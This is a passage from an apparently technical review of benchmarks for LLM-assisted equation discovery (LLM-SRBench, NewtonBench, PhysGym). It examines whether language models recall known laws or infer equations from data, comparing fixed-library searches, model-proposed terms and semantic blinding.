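*LLM-ACES* also shows that the names aren't essential. In its proposed method, the language model is given only anonymous labels and suggests which mathematical operations to allow. PySR then searches for equations, and the program requests new data where the candidate equations give different predictions. With Qwen3-32B, this method found the right form for 69% of the equations in ODEBench. A version without a language model, which used PySR and a statistical procedure for choosing new data, found 62%. Given informative data, an ordinary search can find many of the same equations from the numbers.

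Researchers still use the Feynman set. *InsightSR* (2026) reports recovering 95% of the Feynman equations exactly, and *SymbolicLM* (2026) uses 119 of them as one of its three tests. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) avoids the older benchmarks because strong results on them may partly reflect memorization. It instead uses LLM-SRBench, which Shojaee and colleagues built in 2025 to address this problem. LLM-SRBench has 239 tasks in two parts, LSR-Transform and LSR-Synth.

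### LSR-Transform: solving a known law for another variable

LSR-Transform consists of Feynman equations turned around so that a different variable is the unknown. One of the originals gives the energy E of an oscillator:

E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x²

where m is the mass, x the amplitude, ω the frequency at which something drives the oscillator and ω₀ its natural frequency. The conversion works as follows:

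1. Choose one of the inputs as the new output, say ω.
2. Swap the two columns in the data. For example, m = 2, ω = 3, ω₀ = 1 and x = 1 give E = 5. In the new task, the program gets m, ω₀, x and E and has to predict that ω is 3.
3. Solve the equation for ω with SymPy, a computer algebra program. This gives ω = √(4E/(mx²) − ω₀²), and for the row above, √(20/2 − 1) = 3.
4. Discard the equation if SymPy can't solve it, and discard any rows for which the new formula is undefined.
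5. Have GPT-4o write a new description of the problem.

The 100 Feynman equations gave 471 candidates, of which SymPy couldn't solve 53. Shojaee and colleagues then removed another 307 that were more complex than the originals, which left 111 tasks. They measured complexity by the number of variables, constants and operations, and wanted the equations to be unfamiliar without being longer.

They also say they excluded tasks Llama-3.1-8B could solve without seeing any data. But the other exclusions they report already account for the final count (471 − 53 − 307 = 111), so either this step removed nothing or they counted its removals under another heading.

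### LSR-Synth: adding an invented term

The 128 tasks of LSR-Synth use equations that, as far as Shojaee and colleagues could tell, nobody has written down before. Of these tasks, 36 are about chemical reactions, 24 about population growth, 43 about damped oscillators and 25 about how materials stretch under stress.

For each subject, GPT-4o listed terms that usually appear in its equations and invented others that don't. In chemistry, a standard term for the rate at which a substance with concentration A reacts is −kA. One of the invented terms is kA²/(1 + βA⁴). Together they could give an equation such as

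dA/dt = −k₁A − k₂A²/(1 + βA⁴)

GPT-4o described the invented term as a kind of saturation. A saturating rate levels off, like the loading in Langmuir's equation, but this one grows like A² at low concentrations, peaks at A = 1/β^(1/4), and then falls because the A⁴ in the denominator dominates. A model that recalled a standard saturation law would get the rate wrong at high concentrations.

Each equation then had to pass three checks. A numerical solver had to be able to calculate the system's behavior over time, without the values growing without bound or staying constant. GPT-4o had to judge the equation novel for its subject. Two subject experts then had to judge it plausible after looking at the equation and a plot of its data. For each equation that passed, Shojaee and colleagues generated 5,000 data points and kept the last 500 for testing extrapolation.

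The novelty check is the weakest of the three, because the model that invented the terms also judged whether they were new, without a search of the literature. Still, the test works as long as a term is missing from the equations a model would recall for that subject, even if it appears elsewhere in science.

A numerical solver can also handle an equation whose form is impossible to recover from the data. If A stays far below 1/β^(1/4), the denominator stays close to 1 and the invented term nearly equals kA², another standard term.

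### Results with and without data

Shojaee and colleagues first tested a model without showing it the data. It wrote five formulas from the description, and a numerical program fitted the constants. They then tested three search methods that use a language model, including LLM-SR and LaSR, which combines a language model with PySR. Each could call the model up to 1,000 times per task. The table gives symbolic accuracy, the share of tasks where the formula had the right form.

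| Tasks | GPT-4o-mini without data | Best result with data |
|---|---|---|
| LSR-Transform | 7.2% | 31.5% (LLM-SR) |
| LSR-Synth, chemistry | 0% | 11.1% (LLM-SR) |
| LSR-Synth, biology | 0% | 25.3% (LLM-SR) |
| LSR-Synth, physics | 4.5% | 9.9% (LLM-SR and LaSR) |
| LSR-Synth, materials | 0% | 28.1% (LaSR) |

On LSR-Transform, GPT-4o-mini found 8 of the 111 equations without data. Llama-3.1-8B, the model meant to filter out such tasks, found four. On LSR-Synth there was almost nothing to recall, as intended. But a formula proposed without data can still fit well once a program has adjusted its constants. GPT-4o-mini's formulas for chemistry came within 10% of every test value in 5 of the 36 tasks, but didn't have the right form in any.

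The paper's introduction and Shojaee and colleagues' conference slides give the best results as 31.5% on LSR-Transform and 28.1% on LSR-Synth, but the 28.1% covers only the 25 materials tasks. The best average across all LSR-Synth tasks was about 13.5%, achieved by LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini.

Shojaee and colleagues also compared LSR-Transform with the original Feynman equations at equal levels of complexity, averaging over all methods and models. The rearranged equations were harder at every level, including the simplest. This partly answers the objection that the Feynman equations are merely easy, since both sets describe the same physics at about the same length. The control is imperfect because rearranging an equation often replaces a product with a square root or a division, and a search may try such forms later even if memory plays no part.

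### Close fits with the wrong form

Newer methods fit the data in LLM-SRBench much better, but they rarely find the right form of the equation on LSR-Synth. *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) turns the language model into an agent that can write and run code to analyze the data, test an equation, look at the result and try again. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, SR-Scientist's equations came within 1% of the true values on 63.6% of LSR-Synth tasks, after discarding the worst 5% of predictions on each task, compared with 28.2% for LLM-SR using the same model. Yet the highest symbolic accuracy for any version of SR-Scientist was 7.75%, compared with 5.4% for LLM-SR and 4.7% for PySR, which uses no language model.

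The LLM-SR paper gives an example of an equation that fit the data almost perfectly but would count as wrong for symbolic accuracy. The true equation for one of the invented oscillators included the term −5x·exp(x/2), where x is the oscillator's position. LLM-SR got the other three terms right but returned 5(1 − exp(x)) for this one. The two are close when x is small because exp(x) − 1 is then approximately x·exp(x/2). At x = 0.5, for example, the true term is −3.21 and the substitute is −3.24.

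Low symbolic accuracy can therefore mean that a method has found an equation nearly equivalent to the correct one. It is also evidence against the model having recalled the complete equation, since a model that had memorized it would get its form right as well as fit the data.

Xia and colleagues also tested the agent without letting it analyze the data. It could still search by submitting equations and seeing their errors. The table shows the share of LSR-Synth tasks solved to within 1%.

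| Language model | With data analysis | Without data analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.6% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.1% | 41.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 48.3% | 46.5% |

This is one of the few experiments that help separate inference from search. When limited to trying formulas and reading their scores, GLM-4.5-Air did almost as well, whereas GPT-OSS-120B lost nearly half of its successes. GPT-OSS-120B often used its code to study the residuals, the differences between the data and the current equation's predictions. This is a sensible way to find an invented term, because the residuals show what is missing once the standard terms are in place. But it also used data analysis to set constants directly, which may account for some of the improvement. The scores measure fit, so they don't show how often the analysis led to the right form.

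Later papers have also mostly reported fit. In *A-SR*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) have one language model take turns in four roles, such as proposing equations and simplifying them. With Llama-3.1-8B, this method solved 40.5% of LSR-Transform and an average of 48.3% across the four subjects in LSR-Synth, again to within 1%. *L2G-SR* (October 2026) reports ranking first or second in both error and accuracy on every part of the benchmark, in a comparison that includes A-SR.

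*InsightSR* uses the looser limit of 10%. With Qwen-3.5 27B, it solved 80.2% of LSR-Transform, where the best result at publication had been 50.5%. On LSR-Synth, it ranged from 40.9% in physics to 92% in materials. These results can't be compared with the 31.5% and 28.1% to show progress, because those figures measured whether the equations had the correct form. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) does report symbolic accuracy on LLM-SRBench, with single-digit percentages for all the methods it compared.

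*SurfaceBench* (Kabra, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 183 equations for three-dimensional surfaces, shows the same difficulty. It alters known surface equations, for example by replacing sin(x) with sin(x² + y²). Methods using language models recovered 4% of the equations exactly, and methods without them recovered 6%.

Most of these tests used small models, and the larger models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest current models could do. The scores show more about the search methods built around the models.

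### Recalling a law and rearranging it

Xia and colleagues left LSR-Transform out of their tests because they suspected that models could still draw on memorized equations there. On nearly half of its problems, the error was already small after the first iteration. Fast success is weaker evidence of memorization here than in the earlier case, because one iteration in SR-Scientist can include up to 25 turns in which the agent examines the data and tests equations. A quick solution may therefore owe a lot to the data.

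There is, however, a plausible way to solve these tasks from memory. Suppose a model reads that it must predict an oscillator's driving frequency from its energy, mass, amplitude and natural frequency. It recalls the usual equation for the energy and multiplies both sides by 4/(mx²), which gives

4E/(mx²) = ω² + ω₀²

Subtracting ω₀² and taking the square root gives the answer. The model has reasoned, and it may never have seen the equation in that form, but it hasn't inferred the equation from the data. If the data had come from a law with x³ in place of x², the model would have followed the same steps to the same answer, which would have been wrong.

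Testing a model without data should catch this, since the method needs only the description. The low scores at publication suggest it was uncommon among the models tested then. But those models had five attempts per task, and newer models are much better at algebra, so the share of tasks that models can solve without data is probably higher now.

Zhao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They report results for both direct prompting, which asks the model for equations without an elaborate search, and several search methods. The figures are for accuracy to within 1%, and those for LSR-Synth are averaged over its four subjects.

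| Method | LSR-Transform, Llama-3.1-8B | LSR-Synth, Llama-3.1-8B | LSR-Transform, Qwen3-4B | LSR-Synth, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 34.2% | 7.7% | 24.3% | 17.5% |
| LLM-SR | 34.2% | 24.0% | 26.1% | 19.3% |
| Deliberate Evolution | 36.0% | 25.8% | 50.5% | 24.6% |
| A-SR | 40.5% | 48.3% | 33.3% | 36.3% |

With Llama, search added little on LSR-Transform but raised the score on LSR-Synth sixfold. This would make sense if Llama solved many of the rearranged problems from its knowledge of the original laws but had no such knowledge of the invented terms. Qwen's results fit this explanation less well. Deliberate Evolution scored twice as high as direct prompting on LSR-Transform, so search must have contributed a good deal.

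A reasoning trace could be more useful here than for ordinary recall, because solving a remembered formula for another variable takes several steps, which the model may have to write out. If a trace starts with the energy equation and isolates ω before using any data, that is fairly good evidence that the model derived its answer from a remembered formula.

A model can't solve LSR-Synth by rearranging a remembered law, because no such law contains the invented term. It may recall the standard terms, but it has to find the rest by inference or search. This holds only if the benchmark isn't in the model's training text. The tasks have been public since 2025, so a model trained since then may have seen them. The single-digit symbolic accuracies suggest that such exposure hasn't yet made much difference, since a model that had memorized the answers would have found the right form far more often.

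## A search without a language model on the same synthetic equations

GPT-4o invented part of every LSR-Synth equation, so a model can't solve these tasks by reciting a known law, but a search without a language model might still find the equations. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running PySR on the benchmark with an equivalent number of evaluations. PySR's formulas came within 10% of the true values on 25% to 68% of tasks, depending on the subject, but they had the right form for only 4.5% of the physics equations and none of the others. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that traditional methods can't adequately handle such problems by fitting numbers alone.

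A simpler search than PySR does much better. In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked how many of the equations a program can find by working through a fixed list of terms, without access to the names or meanings of the variables. They call an equation reachable if such a search can recover it from a given list with a given amount of computation.

An equation can be new as a whole and still consist of familiar parts. One of the benchmark's oscillators has the acceleration

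−β sin(x)v − ω₀²x

where x is the position and v the velocity. A damping term proportional to sin(x)v is unusual in physics, but it is just a sine multiplied by a variable, and a short list of simple products would include it.

### Three pools of terms

Yao and colleagues ran the same search on three pools of candidate terms.

- **The library.** For each variable v, a program writes down v, v², v³, sin(av), cos(av), exp(av), exp(−av), log(|v| + a), √|v| and |v|^a, where a is a constant for the search to fit. It then adds products of two variables, such as exp(−av₁)v₂. This gives 30 terms for a task with two variables and 60 for a task with three. The operations come from a published configuration of LaSR.
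- **The model's proposals.** A language model receives the names and meanings of the variables, the subject, the range of each variable and a summary of the data's features, such as whether the output levels off or oscillates. It lists 14 terms in a single call, and a program adds up to 20 products of them. The model doesn't see the measurements themselves or learn how well its terms fit.
- **The union.** This pool contains both sets of terms, without duplicates.

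Yao and colleagues prompted the model only for a list of terms, so there is no reasoning trace to interpret, and the experiment relies on comparing results. All three pools used the same data, fitting procedure and stopping rules on 129 tasks, which include one more physics task than the published count. For each task, the search used at most 800 of the 4,000 training points. Yao and colleagues ran each task with four random seeds, which changed the sample of points and the model's proposals, for 516 runs per pool.

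### The search step by step

The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best available step each time and never goes back:

1. Start with a formula that adds up the variables, each with its own coefficient.
2. Add one term from the pool, refit all the constants in the formula and record the error. Do this separately for every remaining term.
3. Keep the term that gave the lowest error.
4. Repeat for up to five rounds. Stop earlier if the best new term lowers the NMSE by less than 0.1%, or once the NMSE is below 10⁻¹⁰.

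For the oscillator above, the search starts with c₁t + c₂x + c₃v and tries adding each of the other 57 terms in the library. Adding sin(ax)v makes the formula exact when a = 1, c₁ = c₃ = 0 and the other coefficients have suitable values, so the search should finish in the first round without recall or inference. Over five rounds, it tries at most 275 formulas for a task with three variables and 130 for a task with two.

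### Results for the three pools

The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over the four seeds. "Within 1%" means that more than 95% of the test points inside the fitted range had an error below 1%. "Inside and outside" is much stricter and requires an NMSE below 10⁻⁸ both inside and outside that range. "Right form" is symbolic accuracy.

| Pool | Within 1% | Inside and outside | Right form |
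|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 77.7% | 39.5% | 19.8% |
| Model's proposals | 49.8% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| Union | 77.3% | 39.3% | 18.8% |

The library did far better than the model's proposals, and adding the proposals to it made almost no difference. The gap was largest in physics, where the library solved an average of 28 of the 44 tasks to within 1% and the model's proposals solved 7. Physics tasks have three variables, so the library had 60 terms, compared with at most 34 for the model. The gap was smaller in chemistry, where the library solved 33 of the 36 tasks and the proposals solved 28.

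Yao and colleagues also counted how often the library and the model's proposals succeeded in the same run.

| Outcome of the run | Within 1% | Right form |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeeded | 254 | 16 |
| Only the library succeeded | 147 | 86 |
| Only the model's proposals succeeded | 3 | 26 |
| Neither succeeded | 112 | 388 |

At the 1% tolerance, the library accounted for 254 of the model's 257 successes. But the library missed the right form in 26 of the 42 runs where the model's proposals led to that form. The union contained the useful terms in those 26 runs too, but the search with the union didn't find the right form in any of them.

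The greedy search probably explains this. If a library term lowers the error more in an early round, the search keeps it and may never get back to the model's better term. *From Score to Diagnosis* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness in most equation discovery programs, which rank formulas by a single error score that reveals little about what is wrong with them. If the union had kept every success of either pool, it would have found the right form in 128 runs, or 24.8%. The near-equal scores of the library and the union therefore understate what the model's proposals could add to a better search.

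### Fitting an equation with the wrong terms

The library's 77.7% includes equations with terms that the library lacks. Of the 36 chemistry equations that Shojaee and colleagues print, only 12 can be written exactly as a sum of library terms, yet the search solved about 33 chemistry tasks to within 1%. For most of the other 24, it must have used library terms to approximate a missing one.

For example, several of the chemistry equations include cos(log(A + 1)), where A is a concentration. The library doesn't have this term because it never puts one function inside another. But for A between 0 and 1, the formula

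cos(0.535A) − 0.091A

stays within 1% of it, and both of these terms are in the library. Outside that range the imitation fails. At A = 3 the true term is 0.18 and the substitute is −0.31.

A small experiment by Yao and colleagues shows the same pattern. They chose 15 tasks whose equations each depend on one family of functions, such as exponentials or logarithms, and removed that family from the library. The share of tasks solved to within 1% fell only from 63% to 53%. As a control, they removed the same number of irrelevant terms. Removing the needed family lowered the score by 10 percentage points more than the control did, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 21.7, so the difference could be due to chance. On the stricter test, which includes data outside the fitted range, removing the needed family lowered the score from 20% to under 2%. The difference from the control was 20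 points (interval 6.7 to 36.7). The remaining terms could often replace the missing ones within the fitted range but rarely beyond it.

### A library with gaps

The model's proposals helped when the library lacked the necessary functions. Yao and colleagues reduced the library to polynomials, with only the first four powers of each variable and a few products. With this library alone, the search solved 27.5% of the tasks to within 1%. Adding the model's proposals raised that score to 58.1%, and symbolic accuracy rose from 1.6% to 10.1%. With this combination, the search found the right form in all 42 runs where the model's proposals alone had led to it, including the 26 where it had missed that form with the full library.

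So the model proposed useful terms, but the full library had equivalents for most of them. The prompt encouraged this overlap because it instructed the model to choose a varied selection from a list of standard function families and allowed only one adjustable constant inside each term. Prompting for unusual mechanisms might have produced terms that the library lacked.

The full library's high score doesn't depend on its exact list of operations. A second published set, without cosines or freely adjustable powers, solved 70.0% of tasks to within 1%. SINDy, an established method that selects a few terms from a fixed list, solved 55.8% in a single run, even though it didn't adjust constants inside the terms.

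When the library search fails, another search without a language model may still succeed. Yao and colleagues ran a larger genetic programming search, which repeatedly varies and recombines formulas, on 30 tasks that an earlier run of the library search had not solved. It solved 16 to 21 of them in each of five runs.

For most LSR-Synth tasks, a close fit rules out recitation of a published law, but it can't show that the task required a model's scientific knowledge or that the model inferred anything from the data. A model may have inferred something from the data on a particular task, but a program that tries every term on a list would often have got the same score.

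### What the names contribute

Yao and colleagues also used semantic blinding to measure how much scientific context improves the model's proposals. The blinded model still received the ranges and the summary of the data's features, and a program translated its terms back into the original variables before the search.

| Model's proposals | Within 1% | Inside and outside | Right form |
|---|---|---|---|
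| With names and subject | 49.8% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| Blinded | 41.1% | 6.6% | 2.7% |

The search was the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from the lists of terms. A model told that the system is a chemical reaction can propose a standard term such as A·exp(−at), which represents a reaction that slows down over time. This is recall of one part of the equation, since the complete equation isn't in the literature.

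That helps to interpret the larger drop in *LLM-ACES*, where Qwen3-32B lost most of its exact recoveries of published equations. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also found a substantial drop on 26 known equations. On LSR-Synth, hiding the names removed two-thirds of the correct forms even though the complete equations were new. A steep drop when names are hidden therefore doesn't by itself show that a model had been reciting whole equations. The numbers are small, though, as the model's proposals led to the right form for an average of ten or eleven tasks per seed with names and three or four without.

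The better lists didn't improve the final result when the search also had the full library. The union solved 77.3% of tasks to within 1% with named proposals and 77.7% with blinded ones. With the polynomial library, the names raised the share solved from 49.8% to 58.1%.

### Comparing the library with published systems

The library's scores are higher than any that Yao and colleagues found for published systems on the same tasks. SR-Scientist came closest, solving 63.6% of tasks to within 1%, but its symbolic accuracy was less than half the library's. PySR solved 29.5% to within 1%. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (October 2026) reports symbolic accuracy of only 5.2% for PySR and at most 8.8% for SR-Scientist.

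These comparisons are unequal because the methods searched under different limits. For each task, Xia and colleagues allowed programs without a language model 100,000 candidate formulas and programs with a language model 1,000 calls to it. The library search tries at most 275 formulas, but it fits each from ten starting points, with up to 5,000 function evaluations per fit.

A more important advantage of the library search is that it assumes the answer is a sum of short terms, each with its own coefficient, which is how Shojaee and colleagues constructed nearly all the LSR-Synth equations. PySR has to find this structure during its search. All five kinds of two-variable product in the library also occur somewhere in LSR-Synth. Yao and colleagues write that they took no fragments from the true equations. The library does leave out some products that the benchmark uses, such as A·log(γt + 1),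 and those it includes are common in science. But people chose them, and that choice reflects some scientific knowledge even if the search is never given the variables' names.

The symbolic accuracies also depend on a strict judging rule. GPT-OSS-120B compared each formula with the true equation ten times, and Yao and colleagues counted the formula as correct only if all ten votes were yes. Xia and colleagues used the same judge but had people decide split votes. The stricter rule can't explain the library's lead, because it can only lower the library's score. But it makes the smaller differences between pools less certain. Across all conditions, 813 formulas received split votes, compared with 445 that received ten yes votes.

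The experiment tests a narrow use of language models, in which the model made one list and received no feedback, unlike the agent in SR-Scientist. Yao and colleagues also tested Qwen3-Coder-480B, GPT-4.1, GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in single runs. Adding these models' named proposals to the full library changed the number of solved tasks by −3 to +2. All four models date from 2025, and a newer one might propose terms that the library lacks. Yao and colleagues limit their conclusions to this version of LSR-Synth and to the lists and search budgets they tested.

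### Letting the model steer the search

A language model can also help by narrowing a search that is too broad. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of dividing the work. In one, the model itself wrote the forms of the equations. In another, it chose only the variables, operations and maximum length, PySR searched within those limits, and a numerical rule determined which formulas to keep.

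On 74 Feynman equations, limiting the model to these choices gave more accurate predictions than letting it write the equations or using PySR alone. It also used 4.1% as much model text as LLM-SR. Since these equations are famous, the model may have recalled them and chosen the operations to match, so the improvement doesn't show that it reasoned about the data.

When the model wrote the equations itself, it did almost perfectly on one of Shojaee and colleagues' invented oscillators but failed on their bacterial growth equation. Xie and colleagues attribute the successes to memorized knowledge. If so, the model more likely remembered familiar parts of the oscillator equation than the whole equation, though a model trained after the equation was published in 2024 could have seen it.

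PySR can combine operations in a vast number of ways, so a language model can help by ruling most of them out. Yao and colleagues' polynomial library is too limited, so the model helps by adding missing terms. Their full library is already short and well suited to LSR-Synth, so the model can add little.

Yao and colleagues recommend that developers of future benchmarks run a fixed library on the tasks before release, and set aside tasks that need functions or mechanisms outside it. For existing tasks, they recommend reporting the scores of the library, the model and their union together. This isn't yet standard practice. *RISR* (2026), an October paper on a method that uses residuals to guide a language model, compares its results on LSR-Synth with those of eight other methods, including PySR, but none is a plain search through a fixed list of terms.

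## Altered laws of physics and withheld cues

Researchers can also test for recall by altering a famous law, so that reciting it gives a wrong answer. Suppose a model has to find the force between two masses, and the data come from

F = G′m₁m₂/r^1.5

instead of Newton's F = Gm₁m₂/r². Two measurements are enough to find the new exponent. When the distance goes from 4 to 8, Newton's force falls to a quarter of its value, while the altered force is divided by only 2.83. The exponent is then log 2.83 / log 2 = 1.5.

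The example comes from Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*. Other benchmarks also include altered laws, among them *Gravity-Bench-v1*, *SciGame* (2026) and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*

### How NewtonBench alters a law

NewtonBench starts from 12 laws of physics. For each one, Zheng and colleagues wrote three chains of edits by hand, and each chain has an easy, a medium and a hard version. These are two of the chains:

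| Version | Gravity | Heat conduction |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Gm₁m₂/r² | kAΔT/d |
| Easy | G′m₁m₂/r^1.5 | k′AΔT/d² |
| Medium | G′(m₁m₂)²/r^1.5 | k′A^0.5 ΔT/d² |
| Hard | G′(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5 | k′A^0.5 ΔT^1.3/d² |

An edit can't add a new variable or undo the previous edit, and it should make the equation more complex. The constants take whatever units keep the two sides consistent. The edits produce 108 altered laws.

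The hard version of gravity is difficult because the effect of changing one mass depends on the other, a difficulty that has little to do with Newton. In the medium version, doubling m₁ always multiplies the force by four. In the hard version, doubling m₁ from 1 to 2 multiplies the force by 2.25 if m₂ is 1, but by only 1.02 if m₂ is 100. A model that measures one exponent at a time gets different answers at different masses, and has to infer that the masses no longer enter as a product.

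Each law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the plainest setting, the model chooses the inputs and receives the law's output. In the other two, the law is part of a simple or complex apparatus. For the speed of sound, the simple apparatus sends a pulse to a wall at distance d and reports the time t until the echo returns. The model can use the physics of echoes to calculate the speed as 2d/t before looking for the law.

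### Experiments and scores

The model can run up to ten rounds of experiments, with up to 20 measurements in each. The main tests have no measurement noise. The model then submits a formula as a Python function, and another language model checks whether the formula has the right form. In a test on 120 pairs of equations, the checker's verdicts matched those of human judges 98.3% of the time. Exponents have to match exactly, so r^2.02 doesn't count as r².

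The table shows the percentage of correct forms for seven of the 11 models, when they could also run Python code.

| Model | Law alone, easy | Law alone, hard | Complex apparatus, easy | Complex apparatus, hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 82.6 | 74.3 | 38.2 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3 | 66.7 | 60.4 | 22.2 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.0 | 28.5 | 38.9 | 2.1 | 40.9 |
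| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 | 2.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.7 | 27.1 | 26.4 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.5 | 25.7 | 27.1 | 0.7 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8 | 9.0 | 11.1 | 0.7 | 13.3 |

A model that always gave the published law would score zero in every column. To check that models couldn't guess the altered laws, Zheng and colleagues gave three models the descriptions without any data. None found any of the laws, even when told that the laws had been changed. In one task, GPT-4.1 guessed that gravity fell with the cube of the distance, but the true law was the medium version above.

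The same check gave a very different result on LSR-Transform, the set of rearranged Feynman equations. Without data, GPT-4.1 found 35.1% of the equations and o4-mini found 34.2%, both higher than the 31.5% that the best method achieved with data when the benchmark came out. When asked for the mass of an oscillator, o4-mini worked out the usual expression for the oscillator's average energy and solved it for the mass. So rearranging a law no longer protects a test from recall, though altering it still did for the models in this check.

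That protection may not last, because Zheng and colleagues print all 108 altered laws in their paper. The check without data is worth repeating on newer models, such as those that *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) tests on the same tasks.

The tasks are also easier than they would be with real measurements, because their data contain no noise. Even at the lowest noise level Zheng and colleagues tried, 0.0001, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 12% to 16%.

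### With and without a code tool

Access to Python raised the scores of weaker models and slightly lowered those of stronger ones. GPT-5 fell from 75.9% without code to 73.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 65.4% to 63.7%. These losses are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and on the hardest tasks code raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 16.7% to 22.2%.

The four runs that Zheng and colleagues print, partly in summary, show more than the averages do. Two are attempts by GPT-4.1 at the r^1.5 law. Without code, it collected dozens of measurements, including the pair at distances 4 and 8, and then submitted Newton's law. With code, it first divided the measured forces by those Newton's law predicts. The ratios included 1.414, 3.162 and 31.622, but all would have been 1 if Newton's law held. It then tried 71 exponents between 0.5 and 4, found that 1.5 fit best, and submitted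 the correct law.

In the first run, the model probably submitted Newton's law because it had found nothing better. Attachment to the law is a poor explanation, since the same model dropped the law once it could do the arithmetic. One pair of runs can't show how common this is.

The other two runs are by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The heat needed to warm something is normally Q = mcΔT, but in this task it depended on c^2.5 instead of c. Without code, Gemini noticed that the ratio of the measured heat to mcΔT wasn't constant. It wrote out the exponents 2.509 and 2.503, implied by two of its measurements, then settled on 2.5 and tested this on new data. Such numerical work is good evidence of inference, especially as the answer can't have come from a textbook.

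With code, Gemini also found that the published law didn't fit. It then used Python to test variations with whole-number exponents, such as mc²ΔT, and none of them fit. It still submitted the published law, Q = mcΔT, calling it "the most straightforward and universally recognized form of this law". The trace makes it explicit that this answer came from general knowledge, even though the model had already shown that the law was wrong.

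Zheng and colleagues suggest that code leads strong models to settle too soon on an equation that seems good enough. As evidence, they count words in the traces. With code, Gemini 2.5 Flash used words such as "alternatively" less often relative to words such as "verify". They call this only suggestive, and Qwen3-235B showed no such change. With code, Gemini also took 14 measurements per task instead of 23. But GPT-4.1 dropped from 81 to 31, and code improved its results, so fewer measurements alone can't explain the losses.

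### Attachment to the original, or a harder equation

A model that fails on an altered law may have relied on the original, or it may have been unable to work out the new equation because it was too hard. Since the edits make the equations more complex, scores should fall from easy to hard problems in either case.

A program without a language model helps separate recall from reasoning, because it has no memory of the original laws. Zheng and colleagues ran PySR on the laws without any apparatus. They also ran LLM-SR on the speed of sound, where the share of correct forms was as follows.

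| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 83.3% | 25.0% | 0% |
| LLM-SR with GPT-4.1-mini | 80.0% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, no code | 41.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with code | 100% | 100% | 25.0% |

LLM-SR's formulas were judged more leniently, after their constants were rounded and small terms tidied up. PySR's score also falls sharply as the edits accumulate, so much of the decline must come from the equations themselves. Across all 12 laws, every reasoning model found the right form more often than PySR did, so any bias these models had toward the published laws didn't outweigh their advantages.

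Models scored somewhat higher on average on the altered versions of well-known laws, whereas they should have scored lower if attachment to the original laws were the main problem. Averaged over models, altered gravity scored 48.6%, the third-highest of the 12 laws, while the little-known Bose-Einstein distribution came last with 18.1%. The seven laws that Zheng and colleagues class as common on the web average 39%, compared with 33% for the other five. (The paper prints two sets of scores by law, and the second gives 40% and 35%.) The comparison is rough because the laws also differ in difficulty.

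Zheng and colleagues also grade how badly each altered law violates the usual principles of physics. A model biased toward familiar physics should do worse on the least plausible laws. On the easy versions without code, models found 52.8% of the most plausible laws and 60.9% of the least plausible. On the hard versions, they found 21.6% and 15.0%, respectively. These results don't clearly show whether models have this bias, particularly because the grades contain different mixtures of laws.

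The most direct evidence of recall would be a count of the wrong answers that match the published law exactly. NewtonBench gives examples of such answers but doesn't report the count. It also has no tasks with unaltered laws. A model could solve such tasks by reciting the law, so they would be an imperfect baseline, but they would show whether the model can handle the apparatus and experiments when the law is familiar.

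An unaltered task would also help test whether models notice altered laws from the data. In NewtonBench, models are told more than once that the laws may differ from those of our universe. A model could therefore assume that every law has changed, and the benchmark can't show whether it would have noticed the changes on its own. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a control, a simulated room with ordinary physics, alongside 14 rooms that each change one law. A model that reports strange physics in the ordinary room is following its expectations rather than the data.

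### Withholding names and descriptions

Researchers can also keep the law unchanged and withhold the cues that identify it. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) does this with 97 physics problems in which the model runs its own experiments. Each problem comes in versions that give different amounts of prior information, from a description of the situation with named variables to much less. Comparing results across these versions shows how much a model gains from knowing what physical situation it is studying.

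As with semantic blinding, a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the names had helped the model to recall the law or to reason.

Hiding the names in an *altered* law would separate these explanations better, because there the names are a misleading reminder. The table shows what each explanation predicts for accuracy when the names are hidden.

| What names mainly do | Published law | Altered law |
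|---|---|---|
| Prompt the model to recite | Falls | Rises |
| Help it to reason | Falls | Falls |
| Very little | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |

The first two rows predict the same change for a published law but opposite changes for an altered one. Suppose a model finds the r^1.5 law more often when the variables are called x₁, x₂ and x₃ than when they are called mass and distance. The equation is equally hard in both versions, so the familiar names must have made the model less likely to find it. If names mislead a model on some tasks and help it on others, the effects could cancel out in the scores, which is another reason to look at the wrong answers as well.

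### One edit away from a remembered law

Even a model that finds an altered law may have recalled most of the equation. For example, the program in GPT-4.1's successful run assumed that the force was C·m₁m₂/rⁿ, which is Newton's law with the exponent left open, and searched 71 values for n. The model recalled the form of the law and found the exponent by searching. This is still a real use of evidence, and physicists often work by adjusting a known law, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could find a law that doesn't closely resemble one it remembers.

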